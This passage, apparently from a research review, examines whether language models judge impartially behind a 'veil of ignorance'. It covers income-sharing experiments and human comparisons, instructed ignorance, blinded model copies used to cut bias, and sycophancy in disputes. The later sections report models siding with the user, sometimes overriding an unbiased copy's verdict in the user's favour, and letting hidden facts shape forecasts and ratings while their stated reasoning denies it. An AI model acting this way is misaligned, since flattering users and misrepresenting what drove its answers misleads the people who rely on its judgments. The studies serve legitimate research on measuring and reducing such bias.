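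Like people, the models held patients responsible for harmful behaviour. When a model rated the patient highly responsible and still chose the draw, its response usually acknowledged the responsibility but disregarded it for the sake of fairness or equal treatment. The model had not been told to be impartial, and its choice did not save more lives, since there was only one kidney. Favouring Patient A could also be impartial if the same rule applied to anyone with the same history.

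An equal-chance veil would give these models little reason to change their verdicts because, as in the ventilator case, the chooser has a one-in-two chance of treatment whatever the doctor does. If a veil prompt moved the models away from the draw, the chooser's odds could not explain the change. The models might have looked beyond the two patients and reasoned that favouring Patient A encourages people to look after their health, or they might have read the mention of a veil as a request for a definite answer.

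## How models divide income behind a veil

Few experiments have put language models behind a veil in life-and-death dilemmas, but two have asked them to choose how a society should share its income without knowing where in that society they will end up. One of the income experiments repeats a well-known experiment on groups of people, so the models' choices can be compared with human ones.

### A principle for five students

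Frohlich and Oppenheimer thought that philosophers disagreed about the veil because each imagined the discussion behind it alone. Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, had groups of five students in Canada, the United States and Poland hold the discussion themselves. The students read about four principles:

- **Highest floor:** make the lowest income as high as possible.
- **Highest average:** make the average income as high as possible.
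- **Average with a floor:** make the average as high as possible once everyone has a guaranteed minimum.
- **Average with a limited range:** make the average as high as possible while keeping the gap between the highest and lowest incomes below a set amount.

Maximizing the lowest income applies Rawls's difference principle to income, and Frohlich and Oppenheimer used maximizing the average income to represent Harsanyi's position. A group that wanted a floor on income or a limit on its range had to name a dollar figure.

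Each student ranked the principles, worked through an example, passed a test and then made four choices for money. After each choice, the student drew a slip of paper from a bag. The slip assigned the student an income class, for which the student received $1 for every $10,000 of income, and listed what the student would have received under the other principles.

The five students then discussed which principle should govern a larger payment. They did not know which income distributions it would apply to, and they would again draw their income classes at random. A principle needed unanimous support in a secret ballot. If the group could not agree, the experimenters picked a distribution at random. The discussions averaged about 25 minutes.

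The worked example had four possible distributions, shown here in thousands of dollars a year.

| Income class | Chance of being in it | Distribution 1 | Distribution 2 | Distribution 3 | Distribution 4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| High | 5% | 32 | 28 | 31 | 21 |
| Medium high | 10% | 27 | 22 | 24 | 20 |
| Medium | 50% | 24 | 20 | 21 | 19 |
| Medium low | 25% | 13 | 17 | 16 | 16 |
| Low | 10% | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
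| Average | | 20.75 | 19.15 | 19.85 | 18.05 |

Maximizing the average selects distribution 1, and maximizing the floor selects distribution 4. With a guaranteed floor, the choice depends on the amount, so two groups that both vote for a floor may want very different distributions. A floor of $12,000 rules out nothing, which leaves distribution 1 as the choice. A floor of $14,000 rules out the first two distributions and selects distribution 3, which has a higher average than distribution 4. A floor of $15,000 leaves only distribution 4.

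The students knew the chances only in this example. In the four paid rounds they saw the average income but not how many people were in each class, and in the group decision they saw neither. The veil over the group decision was therefore closer to Rawls's than to Harsanyi's.

Across all versions of the experiment, 81 groups agreed on a principle. Of these, 63 chose the average with a floor, ten the highest average, seven a limited range, and one the highest floor. In the discussions, students worried about people going hungry, but also about removing the incentive to work. The floors they set averaged about $11,000 in North America and nearly $20,000 in Poland.

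Frohlich and Oppenheimer concluded that the groups supported neither Rawls nor Harsanyi. The evidence against Harsanyi is weaker than it looks, because his chooser maximizes expected utility rather than expected income. Under the constant relative risk aversion used earlier for the four societies, a chooser in the worked example picks distribution 1 at a coefficient of 1, distribution 3 at 2 or 4, and distribution 4 only from about 8. A moderately cautious follower of Harsanyi could therefore vote for a floor of $14,000. Frohlich and Oppenheimer also cite a theoretical result by Roger Howe and John Roemer that moderate risk aversion leads to a floor with no other limit on incomes.

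Frohlich and Oppenheimer also looked for signs that the veil had failed. The students still knew who they were, and one told their group about "planning to be making a hell of a lot of money". The researchers reasoned that if students' backgrounds strongly predicted their choices, the choices were probably not impartial. But background explained only about 3% of the variation in students' initial support for either of the two most popular principles.

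### The same discussion among model agents

Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*. These agents are language models that act through a series of prompts and keep some memory between them. NormCoRe is their method for documenting the decisions that such a replication requires. The experimenter has to supply or choose each agent's personality, memory and language, which a student would already have.

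The main run had 33 groups, to approximate the 34 human groups in the basic version of the original experiment. It used three Google models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite. Each agent's prompt contained a name, a description of the agent as a college student, a bank balance and a memory of limited length. The agents spoke one at a time in random order and could read the discussion so far. In every round they also received a private prompt to think about strategy and a question about whether to start voting. The discussion ended after ten rounds if the agents had not agreed.

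Deck and colleagues also varied the temperature, either setting it to 0 or drawing it at random from a range of 0 to 1 or 0 to 1.5. The agents received changes to their bank balances instead of real money. They took no comprehension test and could not propose new principles.

Further runs changed the models or the language. The Chinese models were DeepSeek-V3.2 Experimental, ChatGLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-Omni, and the American ones were gpt-oss-120B, Grok Code Fast 1 and Grok 4 Fast. The runs that changed the language used the Gemini models again. The table shows how many groups settled on each principle.

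| Groups | Highest floor | Highest average | Average with a floor | Average with a limited range | No agreement |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Human, basic version | 1 | 1 | 23 | 2 | 7 |
| Gemini, main run | 0 | 1 | 29 | 0 | 3 |
| Chinese models | 14 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 4 |
| American models | 4 | 2 | 21 | 0 | 6 |
| Gemini, English | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 4 |
| Gemini, Mandarin | 1 | 0 | 27 | 0 | 6 |
| Gemini, Spanish | 0 | 0 | 17 | 2 | 15 |

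In the main run, 29 of the 33 model groups chose the average with a floor, compared with 23 of the 34 human groups. Among the model groups, 9.1% failed to agree, compared with 20.6% of the human groups. Deck and colleagues conclude that the agents favour the same principle as people but are more uniform in their choices.

The difference in agreement may come from the procedure. All seven human groups that failed to agree were in Poland, where the experimenters mistakenly had students vote after five minutes and ended the session at the first impasse. Elsewhere, students could keep talking, and every group that needed unanimity reached it. The 9.1% and 20.6% figures therefore reflect different limits, ten rounds for the first and five minutes for the second.

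Among groups that agreed, 29 of 30 model groups and 23 of 27 human groups chose the average with a floor. A gap of that size could easily arise by chance (*p* = 0.18 on Fisher's exact test). The individual rankings are better evidence of uniformity, because the agents' rankings ended up closer to their group's decision than the students' did.

Some of that uniformity was probably there from the start. All the agents in the main run came from one family of models and had a student persona. In English and Mandarin, their individual rankings were already concentrated before the discussion. A unanimous vote among such agents is not comparable to one among five students with different lives. The students also began fairly close together, ranking the average with a floor well above the other principles before their discussion.

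The counts also don't show how high the income floor was. A model group that guaranteed a very low income and one that guaranteed nearly the highest possible income would both count towards the 29. Without the dollar figures, the match with the human groups shows only that both chose some minimum.

### Model origin and language

The principle that model groups chose depended on which models took part. The Chinese models chose the highest floor in 14 of 33 groups, the American models in four and the Gemini models in none. Only one of the 81 human groups that agreed chose it. Nationality is only one possible explanation, because the Chinese and American models also differ in size and purpose. Grok Code Fast 1, for example, is built for programming. The totals combine three models from each country, so they do not show whether all the Chinese models behaved alike.

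The Chinese models' tendency to choose the highest floor presumably came from their training rather than from the Chinese language. When the Gemini agents worked in Mandarin, only one of 34 groups settled on the highest floor, and 27 chose the average with a floor.

Switching to Spanish affected how often the groups agreed much more than which principle they agreed on. Fifteen groups failed to agree, compared with four in English, but 17 of the 19 Spanish groups that did agree chose the average with a floor. The Spanish agents began with more varied rankings and stayed more divided throughout the discussion.

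The agents appear less impartial than the students by Frohlich and Oppenheimer's check. A chooser's decision behind a veil should not change because the discussion is in Spanish. Differences between models are easier to excuse, because two impartial judges can hold different moral theories, as Rawls and Harsanyi did. The human groups did not pass the check perfectly either, since the Polish groups set floors almost twice as high as the North American ones.

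### One society out of four

The second veil experiment is about whole societies and involves no discussion. Dong and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, presented it in a 2025 workshop poster. They gave three surveys to four open models: deepseek-r1, gemma3, phi4 and qwen3. The first survey used the four societies from the earlier risk-aversion calculation, which range from A, where people earn $100,000 or $10,000, to D, where everyone earns $40,000. In the prompt, they told the model that it would be randomly assigned to the high-income or low-income group.

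All four models avoided A, the most unequal society. Phi4 consistently chose D, while gemma3 and qwen3 tended to choose B or C. If a chooser has equal chances and follows expected utility, the choice of society gives a range for the coefficient of risk aversion:

| Society chosen | Coefficient of risk aversion |
|---|---|
| A | Below about 0.5 |
| B | About 0.5 to 1.3 |
| C | About 1.3 to just under 4 |
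| D | Just under 4 or higher |

On this reading, phi4 is very cautious and the others are moderately so. Switching between B and C from run to run does not necessarily indicate confusion, because at a coefficient of about 1.3 the two societies are almost equally good. But the choices do not show that any model made this calculation. Phi4's choice of D also fits maximin, and phi4 may have learned that equal shares are the usual answer to a question about fairness.

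The second survey presented each society with low, moderate and high social mobility, making twelve options in total. Dong and colleagues define mobility as the likelihood of moving from the low-income group to the high-income group. Each model answered 100 times.

| Society | Low mobility | Moderate mobility | High mobility |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0 | 26 | 29 |
| B | 0 | 46 | 7 |
| C | 3 | 60 | 39 |
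| D | 0 | 45 | 145 |

The models accepted more inequality when people had a chance of moving up. Society A, which all the models had avoided in the first survey, now received 55 of the 400 choices, 33 of them from deepseek-r1. This change can be reasonable, since mobility makes a low starting income less likely to be permanent.

Other choices are harder to explain by income. Everyone in D earns $40,000, so moving between its groups doesn't change a person's income, but none of the 190 choices of D were for the low-mobility version. Phi4 chose the high-mobility version all 100 times. This may be a harmless way to break a tie, because picking the option that sounds better doesn't lower anyone's income.

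In societies A, B and C, higher mobility is better at the same incomes for someone with an equal chance of starting in either group, because it can only help. Yet 135 of the 210 choices of these societies were for a version with low or moderate mobility. For qwen3, it was 51 of 56. The models might have treated mobility as also carrying a risk of falling, which would make the moderate version a reasonable compromise. Otherwise, they passed up an improvement with no downside in most of these choices, and it would be a mistake to infer a precise attitude to risk from their answers.

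### When the starting position is known

The third survey assigned the model a position, for example in the high-income group of society A, and asked whether it would stay or migrate. This resembles the missing comparison without a veil. Society D received 190 of 400 choices in the second survey but only 43 of 782 in the third, where 517 went to C.

However, the options had changed too. In the third survey, A had low mobility, B had moderate mobility, C had high mobility, and D had no stated mobility level. The second survey included the same versions of A, B and C. Among its choices of those versions or any version of D, 69% were for D and 14% were for C. In the third survey, 5% were for D and 66% were for C. Either revealing the position or removing the words "high mobility" from D might have caused this reversal, since 145 of D's 190 choices in the second survey had gone to the version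 with that label. The question had also changed from choosing a society to deciding whether to leave one.

The answers do not look self-interested. Someone guaranteed $100,000 in society A would earn less anywhere else, but 92 of the 100 answers from that starting point were to leave. Only 96 of all 782 answers were to stay. The models may have answered as if the question were which society is best, or the mention of migration may have made moving a more likely answer. In either case, there would have been little self-interest for a veil to remove.

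A cleaner comparison would keep the societies from the third survey and change only what the model is told. One version would assign it to either income group at random, and another would tell it which group it is in. Both would need to use the same question and state whether someone who moves keeps their place as a high or low earner.

### Equality, maximin and the form of the question

Society D is the most equal option and also has the highest minimum, so choosing it doesn't show whether a model prefers equality or follows maximin. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) separates the two without using a veil. It gave ten problems from Herreiner and Puppe's 2007 study of people to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are now several generations old. Each model answered every problem 100 times at temperature 1.

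The models had to divide items, and sometimes money, among people who valued them differently. In one problem there are five units of money and three items with these values:

| Person | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Second | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Third | 50 | 5 | 45 |

Giving item 1 to the first person, item 2 to the second and item 3 to the third produces values of 45, 40 and 45. Adding the money to the second person's share brings everyone to 45. This division is equal and also satisfies maximin. Of the people asked, 55.1% chose it. GPT-4o proposed it in only 8% of its answers and Gemini in 2%, while Claude and Llama never did.

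Equality and maximin can also conflict. In a smaller example by Hosseini and Khanna, two people share three items. One division gives each person items worth 35 to them and discards the third item. Another gives one person 45 and the other 65. The second division is better under maximin because the worse-off person gets 45 instead of 35.

People often preferred equality even when it had no other advantage. In one problem, the equal division was neither efficient nor best for the worst-off, yet 32.6% of people proposed it. GPT-4o proposed it in one of 100 answers, and the other models never did. The models more often chose divisions in which nobody would want to swap shares (envy-freeness). They rarely gave priority to maximin, which makes the smallest share as large as possible, and satisfied it mostly when the division was also envy-free.

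The form of the question changed these results. GPT-4o had proposed the equal division once in 100 attempts at one problem, but it chose that division more than 80% of the time when Hosseini and Khanna gave it the same problem with a menu based on the most popular human answers. Claude also strongly favoured the equal division when given a menu, but Gemini and Llama almost never chose it.

The models' explanations suggest why. When proposing a division, they often gave items one by one to whoever valued them most, which seldom produces equality. GPT-4o may have preferred equality all along but failed to find an equal division, or the menu may have led it to consider equality when it otherwise wouldn't have. Either way, a preference measured from a menu may not appear when the model has to design a distribution itself. Both veil experiments use menus, one of four principles and the other of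 societies, so Phi4 might not propose equal incomes if it had to write the income table.

Giving the model a persona that cared about a particular kind of fairness did not reliably help. With a persona that cared about minimizing inequality, GPT-4o divided the income equally about 17% of the time, and the other models almost never did. Personas that cared about maximin or envy-freeness worked better for GPT-4o and Claude, but in fewer than half of their answers. If a model cannot apply a principle that the prompt describes, it could fail for the same reason when a veil prompt leaves it to work out the principle itself, and that failure would reflect poor calculation rather than partiality.

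Hosseini and Khanna also made the model one of the recipients. People's answers did not change significantly when they had a stake, while the models sometimes favoured themselves and sometimes gave up value to benefit others. Researchers could easily add a veil to this experiment by having the model divide the items before telling it which recipient it would be. They could then compare that answer with its answers as an outside judge and as each of the recipients.

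### Preferences without a verdict shift

Neither veil experiment tested the same choice with and without the veil, so the results show what models prefer behind a veil but not whether the veil affected their choices. The Gemini agents might choose the average with a floor even if they knew their incomes, and phi4 might recommend society D even if it were an outside adviser. The tree-harvesting study of people did include a control group who knew their positions when they chose.

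The original income experiment had no such control group for its main vote, so matching its results does not supply the missing comparison. Some of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's later groups learned their positions after choosing a principle. They earned money by correcting spelling mistakes, saw the experimenters redistribute it under that principle, and then ranked the principles again. Frohlich and Oppenheimer found that support for a floor was stable. That experiment tests whether people stand by a choice made behind the veil, not what they would have chosen without the veil.

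The simplest control for the agents would reveal each one's income class before the discussion and change nothing else. If high earners then argued for the highest average and low earners for the highest floor, the veil would have been suppressing self-interest. If the groups still settled on an average with a floor, the veil would have made no difference to the result. Every group would need the same mix of incomes, because a group of mostly low earners could choose a high floor for selfish reasons.

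### Remembering the original experiment

The models may also have read about the experiment. In *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987) tested whether groups would choose the difference principle, and the full text of the 1992 book is free online. A model that recognises the four principles could repeat the students' answer without considering the incomes. Deck and colleagues kept the principles and made only minor changes to the original income distributions, but they did not test whether the models recognised them.

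Even partial recognition could affect a model's choices. When Hosseini and Khanna told models what share of people had chosen each option, the models' most common choices changed significantly. A remembered result could have a similar effect, although nobody has shown that this happened with the Gemini agents.

The results do not settle whether the models' choices come from memory. Much of the writing about the experiment is in English, so recall might explain why the English groups agreed on a floor more often than the Spanish ones. But the Mandarin groups came close to the English ones, and the Spanish agents may have found it harder to coordinate. The Chinese models' 14 choices of the highest floor cannot come from copying the students, who almost never chose it. They could still come from memory, because Rawls defended the highest floor and any account of the veil is likely to mention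 it.

Asking a model whether it knows the experiment would be a weak test, because it might fail to name a study that still influences its answers. A stronger test would disguise the choice while keeping the payoffs, as Cook and colleagues did with the dictator game. Frohlich and Oppenheimer already wrote a suitable version for people. They replaced every reference to justice with neutral language about rules for dividing money in a committee, to check whether talk of justice was influencing the students. Four of the six groups that used this version still chose the highest average with a floor, and the other two chose the highest average without one.

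Researchers could give agents the same neutral handbook with new income tables, including some in which even a modest floor greatly reduces the average. An agent that weighs the incomes should lower or abandon its floor as the loss in average income grows, whereas an agent repeating the famous result would have no reason to.

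## Telling a model not to know something it has been told

Frohlich and Oppenheimer's students did not know which income class they would end up in, because they had not yet drawn a slip from the bag. An experimenter can put a model in the same position by leaving a fact out of the prompt. Under instructed ignorance, the prompt might instead tell the model that it is David, the patient who needs the whole supply of the drug, and then ask it to answer as if it did not know. The model then has to simulate the answer it would have given if it had not been told.

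### Why people find it hard

People are poor at pretending not to know how something turned out. They tend to judge an outcome more likely once they know it happened, which psychologists call hindsight bias. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022) explained this bias to 90 people, then gave them scenarios with two possible outcomes, such as whether treating a hurricane with a chemical would strengthen or weaken it. Participants who had not learned the actual outcome gave it a 50% chance on average, while those who had learned it but had to answer as if they had not gave it 59%.

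People can also agree that a fact should not count and still let it affect their judgment. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, a replication of a 1988 experiment, participants judged decisions by their outcomes even when they accepted that they should not.

Salmen and colleagues showed participants a scenario with its outcome, then showed them the same scenario without it. Their average estimate fell from 59% to 49%, even though they had read the outcome moments before. This result fits badly with the leading theories, which hold that knowing the outcome permanently changes how a person remembers the scenario, so they cannot recover their earlier view. The researchers suggest that displaying a fact implies that it is relevant, even alongside an instruction to disregard it. A prompt that mentions a patient's race and then says to ignore it could likewise imply to a model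 that race is relevant.

People can also pretend convincingly not to know something when they have a familiar behaviour to imitate. Mazor, Firestone and Phillips (2025), in *Pretending Not to Know Reveals a Capacity for Model-Based Self-Simulation*, showed 1,001 adults the solution to a game of Battleship or Hangman and asked them to play as if they had not seen it. The pretenders needed about as many guesses as genuine players, and other people could not tell the two groups apart. Players know roughly what an ordinary game looks like, but someone judging a loan application has no such guide to what they would have decided without knowing the applicant's race.

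A model told to ignore a fact has to guess how it would have answered without it. An experimenter can check this guess by deleting the fact from the prompt and running the same model again. The same check isn't possible with a person, who can't unlearn the fact.

### Sixty-five decisions about a person

In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) used this advantage to test Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They adapted 65 scenarios from an earlier dataset on discrimination. In each, someone must make a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, award a scholarship or pay an insurance claim for flood damage. A "yes" always favours that person.

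Each scenario had eight versions, which described the person as male or female and as Asian, Black, Hispanic or white, making 520 prompts. A ninth version left out race and gender and used "they". The model's answer to this version is the blinded baseline.

Christian and Mazor built every version from one template because the original dataset, which a language model had written, varied in more than race and gender. It described 60-year-old military recruits as "young", "old" or "elderly" depending on their race or gender, so a model that judged those recruits differently might have been responding to the adjective.

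The measure is the logit difference, here the log odds of "yes" against "no". Adding 1.34 to it multiplies the odds by *e*^1.34, or about 3.8, which raises a 50% chance of "yes" to 79% but a 99% chance only to 99.7%. Adding 3.85 multiplies the odds by 47 and raises a 50% chance to 98%.

The table shows the average distance, in either direction, between a model's answer and its blinded answer to the same scenario.

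| Instruction added to the scenario | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Judge only a rewritten version without them | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blinded ones, and asking the model directly to simulate ignorance moved them furthest. The last row comes from a longer exchange in which the user asked the model to rewrite the scenario without race and gender, the experimenters supplied a correct rewrite as the model's reply, and the user then told the model to imagine that it had never seen the original. The model still did not answer as it would have if it had received only the rewrite.

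A model that gives more extreme probabilities will tend to have larger gaps, so GPT-4.1's larger gaps do not show that it was more biased than Qwen. The useful comparison is between rows for the same model. An average gap in logits also doesn't show how many decisions would change, but models told to answer as if they did not know were much more likely to say "yes", particularly where their blinded answer was "no".

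### Less group bias, but a different answer

By another measure, the instructions helped, reducing the overall differences in how favourably both models treated different groups. Both models still favoured Black people under the three short instructions, and Qwen still favoured women. After the rewriting exchange, neither race nor gender significantly predicted either model's answers.

Group bias can fall while the answers move further from the blinded ones. Suppose a model's blinded logit difference on a loan application is −1, a 27% chance of "yes". When the prompt includes gender, it is −0.5 for a woman (38%) and −1.5 for a man (18%). The two answers are one logit apart, and each is half a logit from the blinded one. An instruction then raises both to +4, a 98% chance of "yes", so the model approves almost everyone. It now treats the man and the woman identically, but both answers are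 five logits from the blinded one.

A model can therefore treat men and women equally without accurately simulating ignorance of their sex. An experimenter who checked only whether men and women received the same answer would call the instruction a success, even though a bank that used it would approve loans it would otherwise have refused.

Some instructions also reversed the direction of a model's bias, which the averages don't show. In the scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 favoured men by 0.67 logits without an instruction, but favoured women by 1.95 logits when told to answer as if it did not know the applicant's race or gender. Qwen went from slightly favouring women to favouring men by 1.19 logits when told not to discriminate.

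Some of the shift may come from the wording of the instructions rather than from a failure to simulate ignorance. The blinded baseline had only one prompt for each scenario, so it did not repeat every instruction. Asking what the model would have decided without knowing someone's race might suggest that the user suspects an unfair rejection, which could encourage a "yes". Adding the same question to the blinded version would show how much of the shift the wording causes. The cause matters for explaining the result, but less for anyone using the instruction, who does not get the blinded answer in either case.

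### Consulting a blinded copy

Christian and Mazor then gave each model a tool that let it send a prompt to a blinded copy, a fresh run of the same model without the earlier conversation, and read the answer. The model could use this to find out what it would have said without that conversation.

The models seldom used the tool well without help. When told to ignore race and gender, Qwen used it in 30% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 24%. When told to answer as if they did not know the person's race and gender, Qwen used it in 8% and GPT-4.1 in 35%. Neither used it in more than 1% of cases when told not to discriminate. Under the first two instructions, GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender in the prompts it wrote, but 33% and 18% of those prompts still contained gendered pronouns, as did 78% and 65% of Qwen's.

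To separate writing a blinded prompt from using the answer, the researchers supplied correctly blinded prompts themselves. They put the copy's answer into the conversation and measured how often the original model gave the same answer. Suppose the copy says "yes" 27% of the time, and the original model repeats whatever the copy says 95% of the time. The original model then says "yes" with probability

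0.27 × 0.95 + 0.73 × 0.05 = 0.29

The result is close to the blinded 27%. In the experiment, both models mostly followed the copy. Their answers came closer to the blinded baseline than with any other method, and no group received significantly better or worse treatment.

The copy cannot be influenced by a fact it never received. The experiment tested whether the original model would accept the copy's answer. A simpler system would use that answer directly. Christian and Mazor suggest something similar, in which the model removes the biasing facts from its own conversation and continues from the edited version. Keeping the original model involved could help if the editing removed something important, but it also allows the biasing facts to influence the final answer.

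### Disputes between the user and someone else

In the second experiment, the biasing information was which person in a dispute was the user. Models often favour the user's side, a tendency called sycophancy. Christian and Mazor prepared 60 disputes about shared property, work, inheritance, loans and similar matters. In one, two roommates disagree about whether to wash the dishes right after dinner or leave them to soak overnight.

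Each prompt contained both people's full accounts. The prompts differed only in which account was labeled "my side" and which came first. Unlike in the Reddit disputes, the prompt did not cast the model as one of the parties, and the model's answer should have been the same whichever roommate was asking.

The measure of sycophancy is how much the model's support for a position rose when the user, rather than the other person, held it. The average rise was 16.10 logits for Qwen and 9.34 for GPT-4.1. If GPT-4.1 otherwise found a dispute evenly balanced, a rise of 9.34 would mean it sided with the tidy roommate about 99% of the time when that roommate was the user and about 1% of the time when the user was the other roommate. Qwen favoured the user in all 60 disputes, while GPT-4.1 favoured the other person in a minority of them.

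The models were told not to be sycophantic, to ignore that one party was the user, or to answer as if they did not know which party was the user. Qwen's average bias stayed above 11 logits under all three instructions. GPT-4.1's fell to between 2.5 and 6.6 under most instructions, but telling it not to be sycophantic produced a bias of 5.94 logits *against* the user. In an evenly balanced dispute, GPT-4.1 would then support a position about 5% of the time when the user held it and 95% when the other person did.

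An instruction somewhere between these could bring the average to zero without making the model fair. The model might favour the user in half the disputes and the other person in the rest. Christian and Mazor compared answers dispute by dispute because unfairness to one user does not make up for undue favour to another.

In the prompts for the blinded copies, labels such as "Person D" and "Person Q" replaced "my side" and "their side". GPT-4.1 accepted the copy's verdict 79% of the time overall, 83% when the copy sided with the user and 76% when it did not. For Qwen, the paper reports 94% and 89%, which are inconsistent with its overall figure of 85%, so only the direction of the difference is safe to use. Both models were much less sycophantic than under any instruction alone, but a significant bias towards the user remained.

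Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic, because they saw the copy's unbiased answer and overrode it in the user's favour. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that blinding works. GPT-4.1 overrode the copy in 24% of cases where doing so helped the user, but also in 17% of cases where it hurt them, so most overrides would probably have happened whether or not they helped the user. The remaining difference could come from a general tendency to answer "You", which the copy's verdict reduced but did not remove. The models gave one-word answers, without reasons for disagreeing.

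Overrides are still useful to someone checking the system, because the record shows what the copy received, what it answered and whether the original model accepted that answer. With an instruction alone, the checker sees only a final answer and can't tell whether the user's identity affected it.

### How far this applies to a veil prompt

Ignoring a trait is different from being uncertain which person one will be. If a prompt includes "You will be one of these six patients, with the same chance of being each" and nothing that identifies which one, the model can reason from the odds and has no fact to ignore. A model could fail every test in Christian and Mazor's study and still work out correctly that saving the five gives it a 5/6 chance of survival.

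Their results apply more directly when a veil prompt conflicts with something else in the text. For example, the prompt might tell the model that it is David and then ask it to forget that, describe the patients and then ask the model to disregard who they are, or identify the user as one side of a quarrel. In these cases an experimenter should compare the veiled answer with the answer to a prompt that never included the information.

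The ventilator study of people could not include this comparison. When participants over 60 imagined not knowing their age, their judgements moved close to those of younger people, but nobody could ask the same participants what they would have said if they had truly not known it. Imagining ignorance changed their judgements in the expected direction, but it might have changed them more or less than actual ignorance would have.

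Even the blinded copy in the disputes was not behind a veil, because it judged two strangers and had no chance of becoming either. It was closer to an impartial spectator. A veil prompt would tell the model that it will be Person D or Person Q with equal probability. Comparing the results with those of the ordinary blinded copy would show whether the model's uncertainty about its own position changes its verdicts when the user's identity is already hidden.

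The study also covers only two models, released in 2024 and 2025, and neither wrote out its reasoning before answering. Written reasoning might help a model identify the fact it is supposed to disregard and check whether its conclusion depends on that fact. It could also help the model construct a plausible argument for a conclusion the fact had already suggested.

### Later evidence from newer and reasoning models

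No published study appears to have repeated these comparisons with reasoning models. The closest work tests other kinds of simulated ignorance, and its results are mixed.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, asked nine models, three of them reasoning models, to forecast events using only information available before 2023. The models had to simulate ignorance of events that happened before their training data ended, but were actually ignorant of those that happened afterwards. The researchers scored each forecast by the squared difference between the predicted probability and the result. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

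If the instruction had worked, the models would have done equally well on both sets, but it closed only 48% of the gap. A difference in difficulty probably doesn't explain the gap, because human forecasters scored almost the same on both sets (0.232 and 0.243). With step-by-step reasoning, the remaining gap was larger for the reasoning models (0.097) than for the others (0.067). Yet 98.8% of the reasoning models' written explanations contained no reference to forbidden information, even though their forecasts still benefited from knowing the results.

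That information came from training, so editing the prompt couldn't remove it, and it may be harder for a model to set aside than a sentence about David. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) reports a related failure in models told to reason like a student with a misconception. They could write reasoning that fitted the mistake, but after feedback they abandoned it and solved the problem from their own knowledge. One model also had a version trained to reason, which changed its answers more often than the ordinary version but was less sensitive to whether the feedback addressed the misconception.

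*The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) comes closer to Christian and Mazor's design because the forbidden fact is in the prompt. Zhang had models speak as characters who could not hear or understand something others had said. In one scene, two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in the warehouse, and the character, who speaks no Spanish, has to tell a companion what they said. To allow for guessing, Zhang paired each scene with a twin that hid a different fact and subtracted the rate at which replies named the twin's fact.

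Across 11 open models, characters used the hidden content at a rate 67 percentage points above this baseline when they could not understand the speech and 72 points above it when they could not hear it. Most of the models correctly stated what the character could perceive when asked separately. Five of six commercial models from 2026, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, were at most 9 points above the baseline in the main tests. Newer models can therefore follow at least some instructions to act as if they don't know a fact.

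The models' success depended partly on the format of the prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 0 to 21 points when Zhang both rearranged the prompt and reworded the question. Reasoning made almost no difference on average to the open models when the character could not understand the speech, but more reasoning effort cut Claude Sonnet 5.5's figure from 26 points to 3. When the prompt replaced the hidden event with only what the character could observe, the open models' leak fell to zero, and they could still use facts the character was allowed to know.

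A model can avoid repeating a fact and still let it affect a judgement. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) told GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 models to play survey respondents who had never heard of certain obscure products and organisations. When asked whether they recognised the real items, two of the models each said no to all 96 questions. But the five models tested rated real items with good reputations 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale than invented ones with similar names, such as "Psyllyer humb" for psyllium husk.

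The invented names might simply have sounded worse, and Lee and colleagues did not measure how people who had never heard of the items would rate them. The difference is also small compared with the gap of at least 2.8 points between well-regarded and badly regarded items when the models played experts. But a veil prompt asks for a judgement, so this kind of leak is the more relevant one. Even if a model told to forget that it is David never mentions David, knowing that it is David may still have influenced its answer.

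### When fairness needs the hidden fact

Hiding a fact makes a decision fairer only if that fact shouldn't count, and many people would want the terminal cancer in Harsanyi's pneumonia case to count.

The same can be true of a trait that the law usually protects. Hertwig and colleagues give the example of deciding whom to detain before trial. Women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal histories, ages and patterns of drug use, so a risk score that ignores gender overestimates the danger women pose. Including gender would allow courts to detain fewer people, particularly women, without making the public less safe. Someone might still object to treating a person differently because of the average behaviour of their sex, but removing the word "woman" from a prompt does not settle what equal treatment requires.

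Christian and Mazor designed their dataset to avoid such cases. They did not include "Native American", partly because two scenarios involved travel or immigration to the United States, where Native Americans can have distinct legal rights. They also dropped age because they could not separate unfair discrimination from legitimate or legally required distinctions, such as age limits for joining the military. Their results therefore show how well blinding works once someone has correctly decided what to hide.

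They accept that knowing a fact can sometimes make a decision fairer than not knowing it. They therefore argue that models should learn to choose carefully what information to give their copies, rather than always removing race, gender or the user's identity. For example, a model consulting a copy about bail might remove the defendant's race but keep her gender.

Letting the model write the copy's prompt makes the method more flexible, but it leaves the hardest decision, what to leave out, to a model that has seen everything. A model biased towards the user could remove the user's name and also omit an awkward fact about the user's conduct, and the copy would then give an impartial answer to a slanted case. Because the prompt has to be in ordinary language, a person can compare it with the original and see what is missing, but they would still have to decide whether the missing fact should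 have counted.

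## Telling impartial reasoning from a response to wording

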